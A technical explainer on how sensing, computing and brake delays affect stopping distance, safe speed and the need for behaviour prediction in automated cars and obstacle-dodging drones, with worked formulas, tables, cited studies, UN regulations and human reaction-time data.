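# Latency and sampling rates in automated driving, and whether fast sensing can replace prediction

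## The chain from sensor to brake, and the times that matter

An automated car repeats the same cycle many times a second. It measures its surroundings, decides on a path and a speed, and moves the steering, throttle or brakes. Its sensors are cameras, radar and, in many designs, lidar. Radar times the echoes of radio waves, and lidar does the same with laser light. The technology is in daily use. Waymo, an American operator of driverless taxis, had covered well over 100 million miles without a human driver by the time of its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025).

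Every step from sensing to braking takes time. The car and the people around it keep moving while the camera collects light, a processor searches the image for pedestrians, and fluid presses the brake pads onto the discs. The car therefore always acts on a scene that is slightly out of date. Engineers call these delays latency, and their size bears on whether fast sensing can replace predicting what other people will do.

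### From the ball to the brakes

Suppose a car is travelling down a residential street at 10 m/s (36 km/h) when a ball rolls out between two parked vans. The chip in the car's camera collects light for some milliseconds, then reads out the image and passes it to the computer. *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (Saito, Hagura and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer for production cars whose cameras take a picture every 33 ms and whose lidar finishes a scan every 50 ms. With these cameras, the ball can be in view for up to 33 ms before any picture shows it.

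Software often has no record of this first stretch because its clock starts only when the picture arrives. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) could give only an upper bound for its miniature car, at most about 37 ms for exposure, readout and the lag of the test display combined. The delay can be much longer. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) puts the camera's share at about 120 ms for a full-size car under remote control, from the physical event to the arrival of the frame at the computer.

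In the next step, perception, a neural network finds the ball in the picture and estimates its position. Tracking software then matches the ball across successive pictures to calculate its speed and direction, which a single picture does not give. Meanwhile, other software works out where the car itself is. Yano and Azumi (2026), in *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe this arrangement in Autoware, an open-source driving system. One branch has 20 ms to locate the car, a second detects and tracks objects on a 100 ms timer, and the two meet at the planner. The "chain" is therefore a simplification of a graph whose branches deliver data of different ages.

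The software uses the tracked objects to predict where the ball, the cyclist behind it and the oncoming van will be over the next few seconds. The planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed for that period, uses the prediction to decide whether to brake, swerve or carry on. In Saito and colleagues' system, the plan is a list of 50 points, 0.1 s apart, reaching 5 s ahead. A controller compares the plan with the car's actual motion and issues steering and acceleration commands.

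The car must still turn an acceleration command into force on the road. *Longitudinal Control for Autonomous Racing with Combustion Engine Vehicles* (Pitschi, Sagmeister and colleagues, 2025) describes software that does this for a driverless race car. It converts the wanted deceleration into a force and the force into a brake pressure for each axle, then adjusts the pressure based on its measured value. If a wheel begins to slip, the software lowers the pressure so that the tyre keeps its grip.

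The pressure does not jump to its target. *Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty* (2026) models the build-up as a first-order lag:

da/dt = (a_cmd − a) / τ

Here a is the deceleration the brakes deliver, a_cmd is the deceleration the computer requested, and τ is the brake's time constant. After a time τ the brakes deliver 63% of the requested deceleration, and after 3τ they deliver 95%. Over a longer stop, the lag leaves the car going faster by the same amount as a pure delay of length τ would, so it is convenient to count τ as a delay. UN Regulation 13-H (published on EUR-Lex), which covers passenger-car braking, allows power-assisted brakes at most 0.6 s to reach the prescribed force in an emergency.

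Few of these steps need a separate program. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo, Tesla and the British company Wayve train their cars' driving models end to end, as one system from sensor data to driving decision. Detection and planning may then happen inside a single network, but it still takes time for light to reach the chip, the network to run and the brakes to press.

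Some designs also let sensors bypass the main computer and trigger the brakes directly. *Building the Computing System for Autonomous Micromobility Vehicles* (Yu, Hu and colleagues) describes small shuttles, with a top speed of 20 mph, that can do this with radar and sonar. This "reactive path" takes as little as 30 ms, while the normal route through perception and planning takes at least 149 ms.

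### Delay is one thing, update rate another

The *total delay* is the time from a change in the world to the resulting change in brake force or steering angle. For the ball, it runs from when the ball comes into view to when the brakes start to slow the car. The *computing delay* is the part between reading a sensor and issuing a driving command. The rest is the wait for the next camera image, the camera's own lag, and the lag of the brakes or steering.

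The breakdown of the total delay varies greatly between vehicles. On the shuttles of Yu and colleagues, the computer takes 164 ms on average, including the processing of raw camera images, while sending the command takes about 1 ms and the mechanical parts start to respond after about 19 ms. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* reports a total of about 500 ms for a remotely driven car, of which the camera and the steering mechanism account for almost 400 ms. The steering delay is an estimate, which the researchers obtained by subtracting everything else from the measured total. A faster processor would therefore reduce the delay a lot on the shuttles but very little on the remotely driven car.

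The *sampling period* is the time between two readings of a sensor, and the *sampling rate* is its inverse. A camera with a period of 33 ms samples at 30 hertz (Hz), or 30 times a second. The *update rate* is how often a stage of the software produces a new output. A high update rate does not guarantee a short delay, so a car whose software updates 30 times a second may take longer than a thirtieth of a second to respond.

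Suppose a system has nine processing stages in a row. Each stage has its own processor and needs 33.3 ms per picture. The camera takes 30 pictures a second, and as soon as the first stage finishes one picture, it starts on the next, like a station on an assembly line.

| Picture | Camera takes it at | Last stage starts on it at | Command leaves at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ms | 267 ms | 300 ms |
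| 2 | 33 ms | 300 ms | 333 ms |
| 3 | 67 ms | 333 ms | 367 ms |
| 10 | 300 ms | 567 ms | 600 ms |

After the first 300 ms, a new command leaves every 33 ms, or 30 times a second, but each one uses an image that is 300 ms old. The slowest stage sets the update rate, and the delay is the total time taken by all the stages. In 300 ms the car moves 3 m, and a ball rolling at 2 m/s moves 60 cm.

A faster camera shortens the delay only slightly. If the ball appears just after picture 1, it first shows up in picture 2, and the first command that responds to it leaves 333 ms after it appeared. If the camera ran at 60 Hz instead of 30 Hz, and every stage had a second processor so that the two could take alternate pictures, the system would issue 60 commands a second. The longest wait for a picture would drop only from 33 ms to 17 ms, though, and the worst-case delay from 333 ms to 317 ms. A larger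 reduction would require faster stages or fewer of them.

These numbers are close to those of real systems. Saito and colleagues' production computer starts a new cycle every 100 ms, but the time from the camera's shutter to the planner's output averages 296 ms, so about three pictures are in process at any moment. The controller and brakes add further delay. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (Amaritei, Blackadder and colleagues, 2026) reports an end-to-end delay of 277 ms for a driverless student race car. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025) reports measurements from a full-size car running Autoware, whose cameras take 42 to 120 pictures a second. The car took an average of 522 ms from perception to decision, including 369 ms to pass messages between programs.

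The running time of the neural network alone is also misleading. On the miniature car, the network takes 2.5 ms out of a median delay of 59.5 ms. The gap matters more on a large vehicle with a large model. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a driving test in which a model called DriveVA met a 1.2 s deadline when the researchers timed only the network. It missed the deadline when they timed the whole path from the newest picture to the finished plan, which took 1.50 s at the median.

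### Milliseconds, tenths of a second, seconds

The processes in the chain run on three time scales, and a delay that is harmless on one can be ruinous on another.

Anti-lock braking controls brake pressure and wheel slip on a timescale of milliseconds. When a driver or a computer brakes hard, a wheel can lock very quickly, and a locked wheel cannot steer, so the system has to detect the slip and release some pressure before the wheel locks. *Multi-mode Sampling Period Selection for Embedded Real Time Control* (2015) simulated braking from 60 km/h and found such a controller unstable when it sampled every 10 ms and stable when it sampled every 0.1 ms. The result applies to that model and controller, and many slower designs may work, but it gives an idea of the order of magnitude. A slip reading 300 ms old would be useless here, so these control loops run separately, close to the wheels, without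 waiting for camera data.

Perception and planning take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Designers often split this work into slower and faster parts, because a network that interprets images takes far longer to run than a controller that follows a path. Autoware runs its control step every 30 ms and its object detection every 100 ms. *Beyond Planning* (2026) presents DIVA, a driving system in which perception takes about 16 ms per cycle and the fast control part less than 0.5 ms. The control part can keep correcting the car between perception results. This split lets the car update its steering more often, but it doesn't help the car notice the ball sooner.

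Braking time is speed divided by deceleration. It depends on the tyres, the road and the speed, and a faster computer does not shorten it. Regulation 13-H requires a car to decelerate at 6.43 m/s² or more in its standard test. At that rate a car stops from 36 km/h in 1.6 s, from 50 km/h in 2.2 s and from 100 km/h in 4.3 s. A 30 Hz camera takes about 65 pictures during the stop from 50 km/h. The distance covered depends on speed, deceleration and the total delay.

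### Extrapolation, behaviour prediction and worst-case bounds

Stopping a car takes much longer than the interval between camera frames, so the car has to form some expectation of what will happen before it can stop. "Prediction" can mean several things here.

*Extrapolation* assumes that an object will continue its present motion, usually at constant velocity, so its position after a time t is its present position plus velocity times t. It needs no information about what the object is or intends to do. Saito and colleagues use it to shift late results from secondary sensors to the moment of the camera's exposure. It is accurate over such short spans. If a pedestrian speeds up at 1 m/s², the error is half the acceleration times the square of the time, or 4.5 cm after 0.3 s and 4.5 m after 3 s.

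*Behaviour prediction* forecasts what other road users will choose to do over the next several seconds. According to Amazon Science, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, does this with a neural network. The network takes a bird's-eye drawing of the scene, which includes the road layout, traffic lights and details such as whether a pedestrian is holding a phone, and returns a set of possible paths for every road user, each with a probability. The system forecasts up to about 8 s ahead and updates its forecasts every tenth of a second.

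The ball is the textbook case for such a forecast, since the main danger is that someone will run after it. John Adams' *Self driving cars and the child-ball problem* discusses a 2012 remark that, on seeing the ball, "a human might expect that a child could follow", and that artificial intelligence could not yet reason this way. Adams thought the remark was already out of date. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Robotaxi Stops for Kids Chasing Dogs Chasing Ball into Street* (2025) describes a video of nearly this scene, in which two small dogs chase a ball and two children chase the dogs. The Waymo brakes hard when the first dog runs out. The video does not show whether the software expected the children or simply reacted to the dog.

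A *worst-case bound* is a limit on what other road users could physically or reasonably do, which the car uses instead of a forecast. For example, the car might assume that a child could run out from behind any parked van, and drive slowly enough to avoid a collision, without estimating how likely a child is to appear.

A crash in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026 shows the difference between extrapolating motion, forecasting behaviour and bounding the worst case. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). In that account, a nine-year-old got out of a car in a queue near a school and crossed quickly between two stopped vehicles. A Waymo travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) braked and struck the child, who reported minor injuries. In *A commitment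 to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo puts the speed at contact below 6 mph and maintains that the system detected the child at once. The NTSB has yet to determine the cause. Until the child emerged, the system had no motion to extrapolate. A behaviour forecast would have had to rely on the setting, a school at half past eight in the morning with parents dropping off children. A worst-case bound would have allowed for someone stepping out from the gap between the vehicles, whether or not anyone was there.

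On one view, a car that senses its surroundings often enough does not need to forecast. It updates its picture many times a second, so it detects every change soon after the change begins, and extrapolation covers the short remaining delay. For anything that might happen later, the car can rely on a worst-case bound on speed and distance without guessing what anyone intends.

The opposing answer is that stopping, merging and giving way take seconds however fast the sensors are, so the car must commit to an action before it can tell from other people's movements what they will do. Kai Wang, who directs the prediction team at Zoox, calls forecasting other people's intentions and movements "a core component of safe, autonomous driving".

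## Stopping distance and the time left to decide

A car that brakes for a stationary obstacle covers ground in two stages. During the total delay τ the brakes have not yet responded, so the car keeps its speed v and travels vτ. It then slows at a deceleration a. Its speed falls steadily from v to zero, so it averages v/2 over a braking time of v/a, and the braking distance is the product of the two, v²/(2a). The stopping distance d is the sum of both stages:

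d = vτ + v²/(2a)

The first term grows in proportion to speed and the second with its square. Faster sensing and computing shorten only the first.

The table below assumes a total delay of 0.3 s and a deceleration of 7 m/s² on a dry road and 5 m/s² on a wet one, though grip on wet roads varies widely. The last column shows the stopping distance with a delay of 10 ms, which is less than the time between two frames from a 60 Hz camera.

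| Speed and road | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Stopping distance | Stopping distance with a 10 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h, dry | 4.2 m | 13.8 m | 17.9 m | 13.9 m |
| 50 km/h, wet | 4.2 m | 19.3 m | 23.5 m | 19.4 m |
| 120 km/h, dry | 10.0 m | 79.4 m | 89.4 m | 79.7 m |
| 120 km/h, wet | 10.0 m | 111.1 m | 121.1 m | 111.4 m |

On a dry motorway, cutting the delay from 300 ms to 10 ms shortens the 89 m stopping distance by about 10 m. Rain adds 32 m, more than three times that reduction. In town the same cut saves only 4 m, but that is more than a fifth of the stopping distance.

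### The time left to decide

Suppose the car detects the obstacle at a distance R, its sensing range. Braking will take up v²/(2a) of that distance. The car covers the rest at speed v, which takes

t = (R − v²/(2a)) / v

This is the longest total delay with which the car can still stop in time. At 120 km/h on a dry road, a car that detects an object 100 m away has 21 m more than it needs to brake, which it covers in about 0.6 s. If its total delay is 0.3 s, it could use the remaining 0.3 s to check the object in a few more images before committing to an emergency stop. On the wet road, braking alone takes 111 m, so the formula gives −0.3 s and the car would hit the object even with no delay.

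A negative result means that the car was driving too fast for its sensors. Setting the stopping distance equal to R gives the quadratic equation v² + 2aτv − 2aR = 0, and its positive solution is the highest safe speed:

v_max = √(a²τ² + 2aR) − aτ

With 100 m of range on a dry road, the highest safe speed is 127 km/h with a delay of 0.3 s and 134 km/h with a delay of 10 ms. With 18 m of range, as on a street where parked vans hide the pavement, the speeds are 50 km/h and 57 km/h. The gain is about 7 km/h in both cases. As long as aτ is small next to √(2aR), each tenth of a second of delay lowers the safe speed by roughly 0.7 m/s (2.5 km/h), whatever the range. Cutting the delay therefore raises the safe speed by a larger proportion on the street than on the motorway. On the motorway, a sensor that reached 10 m further would raise it as much as the whole cut in delay.

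*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) turns this speed limit into a safety guarantee. A simple lidar algorithm checks for obstacles that the main system's neural networks have missed, and brakes for them. Engineers can work out exactly which obstacles this algorithm will detect, which they cannot do for a neural network. If the car stays below v_max and certain conditions on visibility and road shape hold, it avoids every stationary obstacle above a set height.

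The range in this guarantee is the distance at which the algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of the set height, less a safety margin. It can be shorter than the lidar's nominal range, which is 75 m for the roof lidar in a public Waymo dataset. The proof includes only the worst-case computing time as delay, so applying it to a real car would require adding the time the brakes take to respond.

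Detection range also depends on the object's size. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) describes a camera system that drones use to detect and avoid other aircraft. The system reliably detects an aircraft once it covers about 14 pixels, so an aircraft twice as large can be detected from twice as far. The resulting ranges are 287 m for a six-rotor drone and 525 m for a larger aircraft. These leave about 14 s and 13 s before a head-on collision, so a delay of 0.3 s hardly matters.

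Kelly (1994), in *A Partial Analysis of the High Speed Autonomous Navigation Problem*, points out that highway drivers often go too fast to stop for a stationary obstacle that appears around a bend. They assume that the road is clear, and Kelly argues that this assumption makes fast driving possible. An automated car that always keeps to the safe speed given by the formula has to drive more slowly than they do. If it matches their speed, it relies on a simple forecast that nothing is standing just out of sight.

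### What a late reaction costs

A car that reacts too late still loses speed before the collision. It starts to brake with R − vτ metres left, and each metre of braking reduces the square of its speed by 2a. It therefore reaches the obstacle at

v_impact = √(v² − 2a(R − vτ))

If the expression under the root is negative, the car stops in time. If vτ is larger than R, the car hits the obstacle at full speed before the brakes act.

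In the 50 km/h case on a dry road, a car with a delay of 0.3 s just stops for an object 18 m away. With a delay of 0.5 s, it hits the object at about 22 km/h. A delay that exceeds the limit by Δτ gives an impact speed of √(2avΔτ). Because of the square root, the first few hundredths of a second over the limit add the most to the impact speed. A car that is 0.05 s over the limit hits the object at 11 km/h, and quadrupling the excess only doubles that speed.

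The Santa Monica crash illustrates how small these margins can be. The car was travelling at 17 mph, and Waymo puts the speed at contact below 6 mph. Assuming the car braked at 7 m/s², it would have stopped short of the child if the brakes had acted 0.07 s sooner. If the total delay was 0.3 s, approaching 1 mph slower would also have been enough. These figures are rough because the actual deceleration and delay may have been different.

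A shorter delay also lowers the impact speed when a collision is unavoidable. On the wet motorway, a car that detects an object at 100 m hits it at 52 km/h with a delay of 0.3 s and at 39 km/h with a delay of 10 ms.

### What sets the deceleration

On a level road, the tyres can brake the car with a force of at most μ times its weight, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road. Kelly calculates the braking distance s by setting the car's kinetic energy, ½Mv², equal to the work friction does, μMgs, where M is the car's mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². The mass cancels, which leaves s = v²/(2μg), so the deceleration is μg. The 7 m/s² used above corresponds to a friction coefficient of about 0.7.

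Kelly compares this formula with braking tests of a Humvee, a military off-road vehicle. The Humvee stopped in 11 m from 11.2 m/s (40 km/h), in 6 m from 8.9 m/s, in 3 m from 6.7 m/s and in 1 m from 4.5 m/s. These results give friction coefficients between 0.5 and 1.0. The short stops give less reliable estimates, because an error of half a metre changes the result a great deal. The longest stop implies a deceleration of 5.7 m/s². Kelly uses the cautious value of 0.5 for the rest of the analysis.

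A loaded car stops in roughly the same distance as an empty one if its brakes are strong enough to use all of its tyres' grip, because mass cancels out of the calculation. Load matters more when the brakes set the limit, for example on a heavily laden vehicle. Slope also changes the stopping distance, because gravity pulls the car along the road. A 5% descent takes about 0.5 m/s² off the deceleration and adds about 6 m to the dry stop from 120 km/h, the same as an extra 0.18 s of delay.

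A car's available deceleration is not known in advance. If the software always assumes a wet road, it has to keep the car below 109 km/h with 100 m of sensing range, even on dry days when 127 km/h would be safe. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same problem for air taxis. Its control software continuously estimates the deceleration that the aircraft can achieve and passes it to the software that sets the speed limit. This is harder for a car, because the maximum grip of its tyres is difficult to estimate until it brakes or corners hard.

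The brakes also need time to reach full force. In a hydraulic brake, a pump or booster has to push fluid to the wheels before the pads press fully on the discs. An electromechanical brake has an electric motor at each wheel, so there is no fluid pressure to build up. If the deceleration rises evenly to its full value over a build-up time t_b, the stopping distance grows by almost exactly v·t_b/2, as much as a delay of t_b/2 before full braking would add.

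Brakes that took the full 0.6 s that Regulation 13-H allows would add about 4 m to a stop from 50 km/h and 10 m to one from 120 km/h, as much as the entire 0.3 s delay in the table. If an electromechanical brake reached full force 0.2 s sooner than a hydraulic one, it would shorten the stop by 1.4 m at 50 km/h and 3.3 m at 120 km/h.

### When the delay outweighs the braking

Kelly's report dates from a time when computers were much slower, and it shows how far the balance has moved since. It adds up the worst-case reaction time as follows:

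reaction time = sensor delay + 2 × software cycle + communication delay + actuator delay

The software cycle counts twice because an obstacle can appear just after a cycle has begun. The software then finishes that cycle without the obstacle in its input and needs another full cycle to process it.

The distance covered during the delay equals the braking distance when v = 2aτ. Below that speed most of the stopping distance comes from the delay, and above it most comes from braking. With Kelly's friction coefficient of 0.5 and reaction time of 2 s, this speed is about 20 m/s (72 km/h). Kelly considers speeds up to 10 m/s. At 10 m/s a vehicle travels 20 m before it starts braking and another 10 m while braking, so a faster computer was the best way to shorten the stop. For a car with a delay of 0.3 s and a deceleration of 7 m/s², the two distances are equal at only 15 km/h. At 120 km/h its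 braking distance is eight times the distance covered during the delay.

### Moving obstacles and swerving

If the vehicle ahead is driving steadily at a lower speed, the following car needs a gap of Δv·τ + Δv²/(2a), where Δv is the difference in speed. A car at 120 km/h that comes up behind a lorry at 80 km/h needs a gap of 12 m to slow to the lorry's speed, compared with 89 m to stop for a stationary object.

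A car ahead that brakes also travels some distance before it stops. Suppose both cars start at speed v, the leader brakes at a_lead, and the follower brakes at a, which is no greater than a_lead. To avoid a collision, the follower needs a gap of

gap = vτ + v²/(2a) − v²/(2a_lead)

If the leader and follower brake equally hard, their braking distances cancel and the follower needs a gap of only vτ, the distance it travels during its delay. At 120 km/h that gap is 10 m with a delay of 0.3 s and 33 cm with a delay of 10 ms. The shorter delay reduces the required distance by a much larger proportion here than in a stop for a stationary obstacle. The advantage shrinks if the leader has better brakes. If the leader brakes at 9 m/s² and the follower at 7 m/s², the follower needs 28 m with the longer delay and 18 m with the shorter one. If the leader crashes and stops instantly, the follower needs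 its full stopping distance.

An obstacle moving towards the car shortens the gap throughout the stop. *Safe Driving Speed for Self-driving Car*, a blog post, calculates this extra distance as the obstacle's speed times the sum of the delay and the braking time. At 50 km/h on a dry road, a cyclist riding towards the car at 5 m/s adds 11.4 m. The delay accounts for 1.5 m of that and the 2 s of braking for the rest, so even a car that reacts instantly needs an assumption about where the cyclist will go. The blog post also adds a margin for errors in measured speed, which grows with the duration of the stop. An uncertainty of 0.5 m/s adds a little over 2 m in this example.

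At high speeds, swerving can take less distance than braking. To move sideways by a distance w, a car accelerates sideways for the first half and decelerates for the second, which takes 2√(w/a_y), where a_y is the sideways acceleration. Kelly limits a_y to half of g, or about 5 m/s². At that limit, a car takes 1.3 s to move 2 m to the side. Including the delay, this swerve takes 52 m at 120 km/h, while a full stop takes 89 m. At 50 km/h, the swerve takes 22 m and the stop 18 m. If the steering and brakes respond equally fast, the 2 m swerve needs less distance than a full stop above about 64 km/h.

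Steering can respond more slowly than braking. Kelly notes that on the vehicles of the time, the steering could take as much as 3 s to reach the required angle. If the obstacle is too wide to pass, the vehicle must turn through a quarter circle, and at the same friction limit the radius of that turn is twice the braking distance. A swerve also needs space beside the car that stays free until the swerve is complete.

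### Why drones gain more from low delay

Drones usually avoid obstacles by swerving, and roboticists have studied in detail how delay limits their speed. In *How Fast Is Too Fast?* (2019), Davide Falanga and colleagues consider a robot that wants to arrive as soon as possible and therefore keeps its forward speed while it dodges stationary obstacles. The robot reaches an obstacle at range R after a time R/v. By then it must have reacted and moved aside by r, the combined radius of robot and obstacle. The swerve formula for cars applies here too, and the highest safe speed is

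v_max = R / (τ + 2√(r/a))

*RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (Mandaokar and Rinner, 2026) uses this formula to compare the sensors in the 2019 analysis. These include an event camera, whose pixels each report changes in brightness within microseconds instead of waiting for the next full picture. With a range of 2 m, a combined radius of 0.8 m and a sideways acceleration of 10 m/s², an ordinary camera with a 26 ms delay allows a speed of 3.38 m/s, and an event camera with a 7 ms delay allows 3.49 m/s, which is 3% more. A car that must stop within 18 m gains less than 1% in safe speed from the same cut in delay.

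The advantage of an event camera grows with the drone's agility. Drone Below's *Event Cameras Help Autonomous Drones Duck and Dive* (2019) reports that an event camera would raise the safe speed by about 12% for a drone whose thrust is 20 times its weight. The best drones at the time had a thrust of about 10 times their weight.

The reason is how long the manoeuvre takes. The drone in the comparison needs 0.57 s to move aside, and one that accelerates at 200 m/s² needs 0.13 s, so a 20 ms delay is a noticeable share of the total. A car needs 2 s to stop from 50 km/h and almost 5 s from 120 km/h, because its tyres don't have enough grip for it to accelerate like a drone. A drone flying between nearby obstacles may also have very little time overall. The University of Zurich describes one that dodges a ball coming at it at 10 m/s from 3 m away, which leaves 0.3 s to detect the ball and move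 away.

The 2019 formula covers stationary obstacles. Mandaokar and Rinner extend it to moving ones by replacing the drone's speed with the closing speed v_c, at which drone and obstacle approach each other. They also require the drone to finish its dodge before the obstacle comes within r, and they count the time that the tracking software takes to decide that a dodge is necessary. The drone must start to react before the obstacle is closer than

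d_crit = r + v_c(τ + √(2r/a))

The last term is shorter than before because the drone only has to get out of the way in time and can slow its sideways motion afterwards.

They tested the extended analysis on a small drone with a radar. People threw balls at it during 20 indoor and 39 outdoor manoeuvres, at closing speeds of up to 14.6 m/s, and the drone avoided every ball. Processing a radar reading took about 14 ms, the decision typically took 61 ms in the indoor flights, and the dodge took 0.33 s. At the highest closing speed, 10 ms of extra delay increases the critical distance by only 15 cm. When hovering outdoors, the drone began to dodge when the ball was 8 to 9.5 m away on average, while the event-camera system they compare it with reacts at about 3 m. They conclude that detection range matters more than delay.

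However, when they replayed their recordings of 300 throws with only every third radar reading, which lowered the rate from 100 to 33 Hz, the drone noticed the balls later. If every ball is assumed to be heading for the drone's centre, the number of throws in which it reacted before the critical distance fell from 283 to 183. With the balls' real paths, the number fell only from 298 to 288.

Fast processing also does not help much if the drone responds badly. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2021) extends the 2019 formula to include the time a drone needs to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. The paper also compares three flight systems in simulation, with a pole 6 m ahead. Two of them were a system that picks from a small set of ready-made manoeuvres, which needed 19 ms of processing, and one that builds a map first, which needed 65 ms. With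 perfect distance measurements, both avoided the pole every time at up to 5 m/s and began to fail at higher speeds. The faster system had no manoeuvre sharp enough, and the mapping system often tried to stop when it should have swerved.

With realistic measurement errors, the mapping system failed at 5 m/s and above, because it needed two or three images to confirm that the pole was there. The third system, a neural network trained to turn distance images directly into flight paths, took 10 ms on the same processor. It avoided the pole every time at speeds up to 7 m/s, even with the measurement errors.

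## Reaction times of human drivers, in the rules and in deployed systems

A total delay of 0.3 s is usually judged against a human driver's *brake reaction time*, which runs from the appearance of a hazard until the foot touches the brake pedal. The brakes then take a moment to act, so a fair comparison with a car's total delay adds 0.1 to 0.2 s to the human figure.

### How quickly people brake

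A driver's reaction time depends a lot on whether the driver is expecting a signal. Johansson and Rumar (1971), in *Drivers' Brake Reaction Times*, told 321 motorists to brake when they heard a horn, which would sound somewhere in the next 10 km. Half of them braked within 0.66 s. In a second experiment, five drivers took 1.35 times as long when the signal surprised them. Applying that ratio to the first result gives a median of about 0.9 s for surprised drivers.

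A horn is easy to notice, but drivers usually have to recognise a hazard by sight. For *Perception-Response Time to Unexpected Roadway Hazards* (1986), Olson and Sivak put a piece of foam rubber on the road just past the crest of a hill, and about 95% of the 64 unsuspecting drivers who came upon it responded within 1.6 s. Green's review of such experiments, *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (2000), gives reaction times of roughly 0.7 s for a driver who expects to brake, 1.25 s for an ordinary event such as the brake lights of the car ahead, and 1.5 s for a surprise, such as an object that suddenly moves into the car's path.

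People react faster in tests where they only have to press a button. Amaritei and colleagues cite 330 ms for elite racing drivers and 370 ms for other people, compared with 600 to 700 ms for typical reactions while driving. The student race car they describe has a delay of 277 ms, which is shorter than all of these. They warn that the comparison is loose, because a racing driver who knows the track has often prepared a response before anything happens.

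A measured reaction time also depends on when the clock starts. A horn sounds at a definite moment, but most hazards develop gradually. Suppose a car doing 120 km/h comes up behind a lorry doing 80 km/h. The driver can tell that the gap is closing mainly because the lorry's image grows. The angle it fills grows at a rate of about WΔv/d², where W is the lorry's width, Δv the difference in speed and d the gap. People begin to notice this growth at around 0.003 radians per second, which for a lorry 2.5 m wide happens at a gap of 96 m. If the clock starts when the lorry comes into view at 200 m, an attentive driver's reaction time may exceed 9 s, mostly because the image at first grows too slowly to notice.

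Drivers also respond to what they expect to happen. Someone who sees brake lights three cars ahead may lift off the accelerator before the nearest car slows, and so has a negative reaction time to that car. Schoettle (2017), in *Sensor Fusion*, rates machines above people for speed and consistency but below them for reasoning about ambiguous situations, and counts experienced drivers' ability to anticipate others among the things that make human drivers hard to replace. Consistent with this, Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, notes in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that old drivers have much better safety records than young drivers, despite slower reflexes.

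### The reaction times written into rules

Regulators need a number all the same. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), from the United Nations body that writes vehicle rules, covers systems that keep a car in its motorway lane without the driver's attention. One of its requirements concerns a slower vehicle that cuts in from the next lane. If the vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s beforehand, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is greater than

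Δv/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

While the car brakes at 6 m/s² to match the other vehicle's speed, the gap shrinks by Δv²/(2 × 6 m/s²), where Δv is the initial closing speed. The time-to-collision threshold is that distance divided by Δv, plus 0.35 s for delay. A car at 60 km/h must therefore avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in at 30 km/h with a time to collision of 1.04 s, which is a gap of less than 9 m.

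Manufacturers can use two simulated drivers to work out which collisions their system has to prevent. One comes from the regulation's original text and the other from a later amendment. UNECE describes them as models of a "competent and careful" human. The automated car may do better, and the regulation was written with the expectation that it sometimes will.

The first simulated driver does not react until a threshold is crossed. In a cut-in, the other vehicle's centre must be more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane, since vehicles normally wander by about that much. When the vehicle ahead brakes, its deceleration must exceed 5 m/s². The driver then spends 0.4 s judging the risk, and the car starts to slow 0.75 s later, 1.15 s after the threshold is crossed. The braking builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²).

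The second driver has a reaction time of 0.75 s but brakes in proportion to the danger. It compares the current gap with the gaps it would need to stop behind the other vehicle with comfortable braking at 4 m/s² and with maximum braking at 6 m/s². These two distances are calculated with the same kind of arithmetic as following-distance rules built on worst-case bounds. If it is doing 60 km/h and the other vehicle 40 km/h, the comfortable distance is 40 m and the minimum is 27 m. At a gap of 35 m it brakes at about 2.2 m/s², just over half its comfortable maximum. It exceeds 4 m/s² only when the gap falls below 8 m, where gentle braking would no longer remove the speed difference in time.

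Neither model drives much like a person. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* concludes that the first does not behave like the careful driver it is meant to represent, that the second seems too careful, and that neither accounts for how urgent a situation is. In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre similarly objects to any model that either does nothing or brakes fully, because such a model leaves out defensive driving and anticipation. The second model does ease off early, but only in response to distances and speeds, so, like the first, it would not slow down for a school.

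Road designers want a reaction time that covers nearly all drivers, including tired and elderly ones. The American handbook, published by AASHTO, the association of state highway departments, assumes a reaction time of 2.5 s and a deceleration of 3.4 m/s². With these figures, a road designed for 120 km/h must give drivers a clear view of about 247 m. Schoettle estimates that a driver using dipped headlights can see a pedestrian at about 75 m, so a driver at full speed on such a road at night is relying on the road being empty. Kelly made the same observation about bends.

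The table applies the different assumptions to a stop from 50 km/h, counting half the braking build-up time as delay. It includes Waymo's (2023) illustration of the effects of speeding, in which the driver reacts in 0.7 s and brakes at 0.6 g.

| Assumption | Time until braking begins | Full deceleration | Stopping distance from 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated car in the earlier examples | 0.3 s | 7 m/s² | 18 m |
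| Waymo, speeding illustration | 0.7 s | 5.9 m/s² | 28 m |
| UNECE, second simulated driver at full braking | 0.75 s | 6 m/s² | 30 m |
| UNECE, first simulated driver | 1.15 s | 7.6 m/s² | 33 m |
| American road design | 2.5 s | 3.4 m/s² | 63 m |

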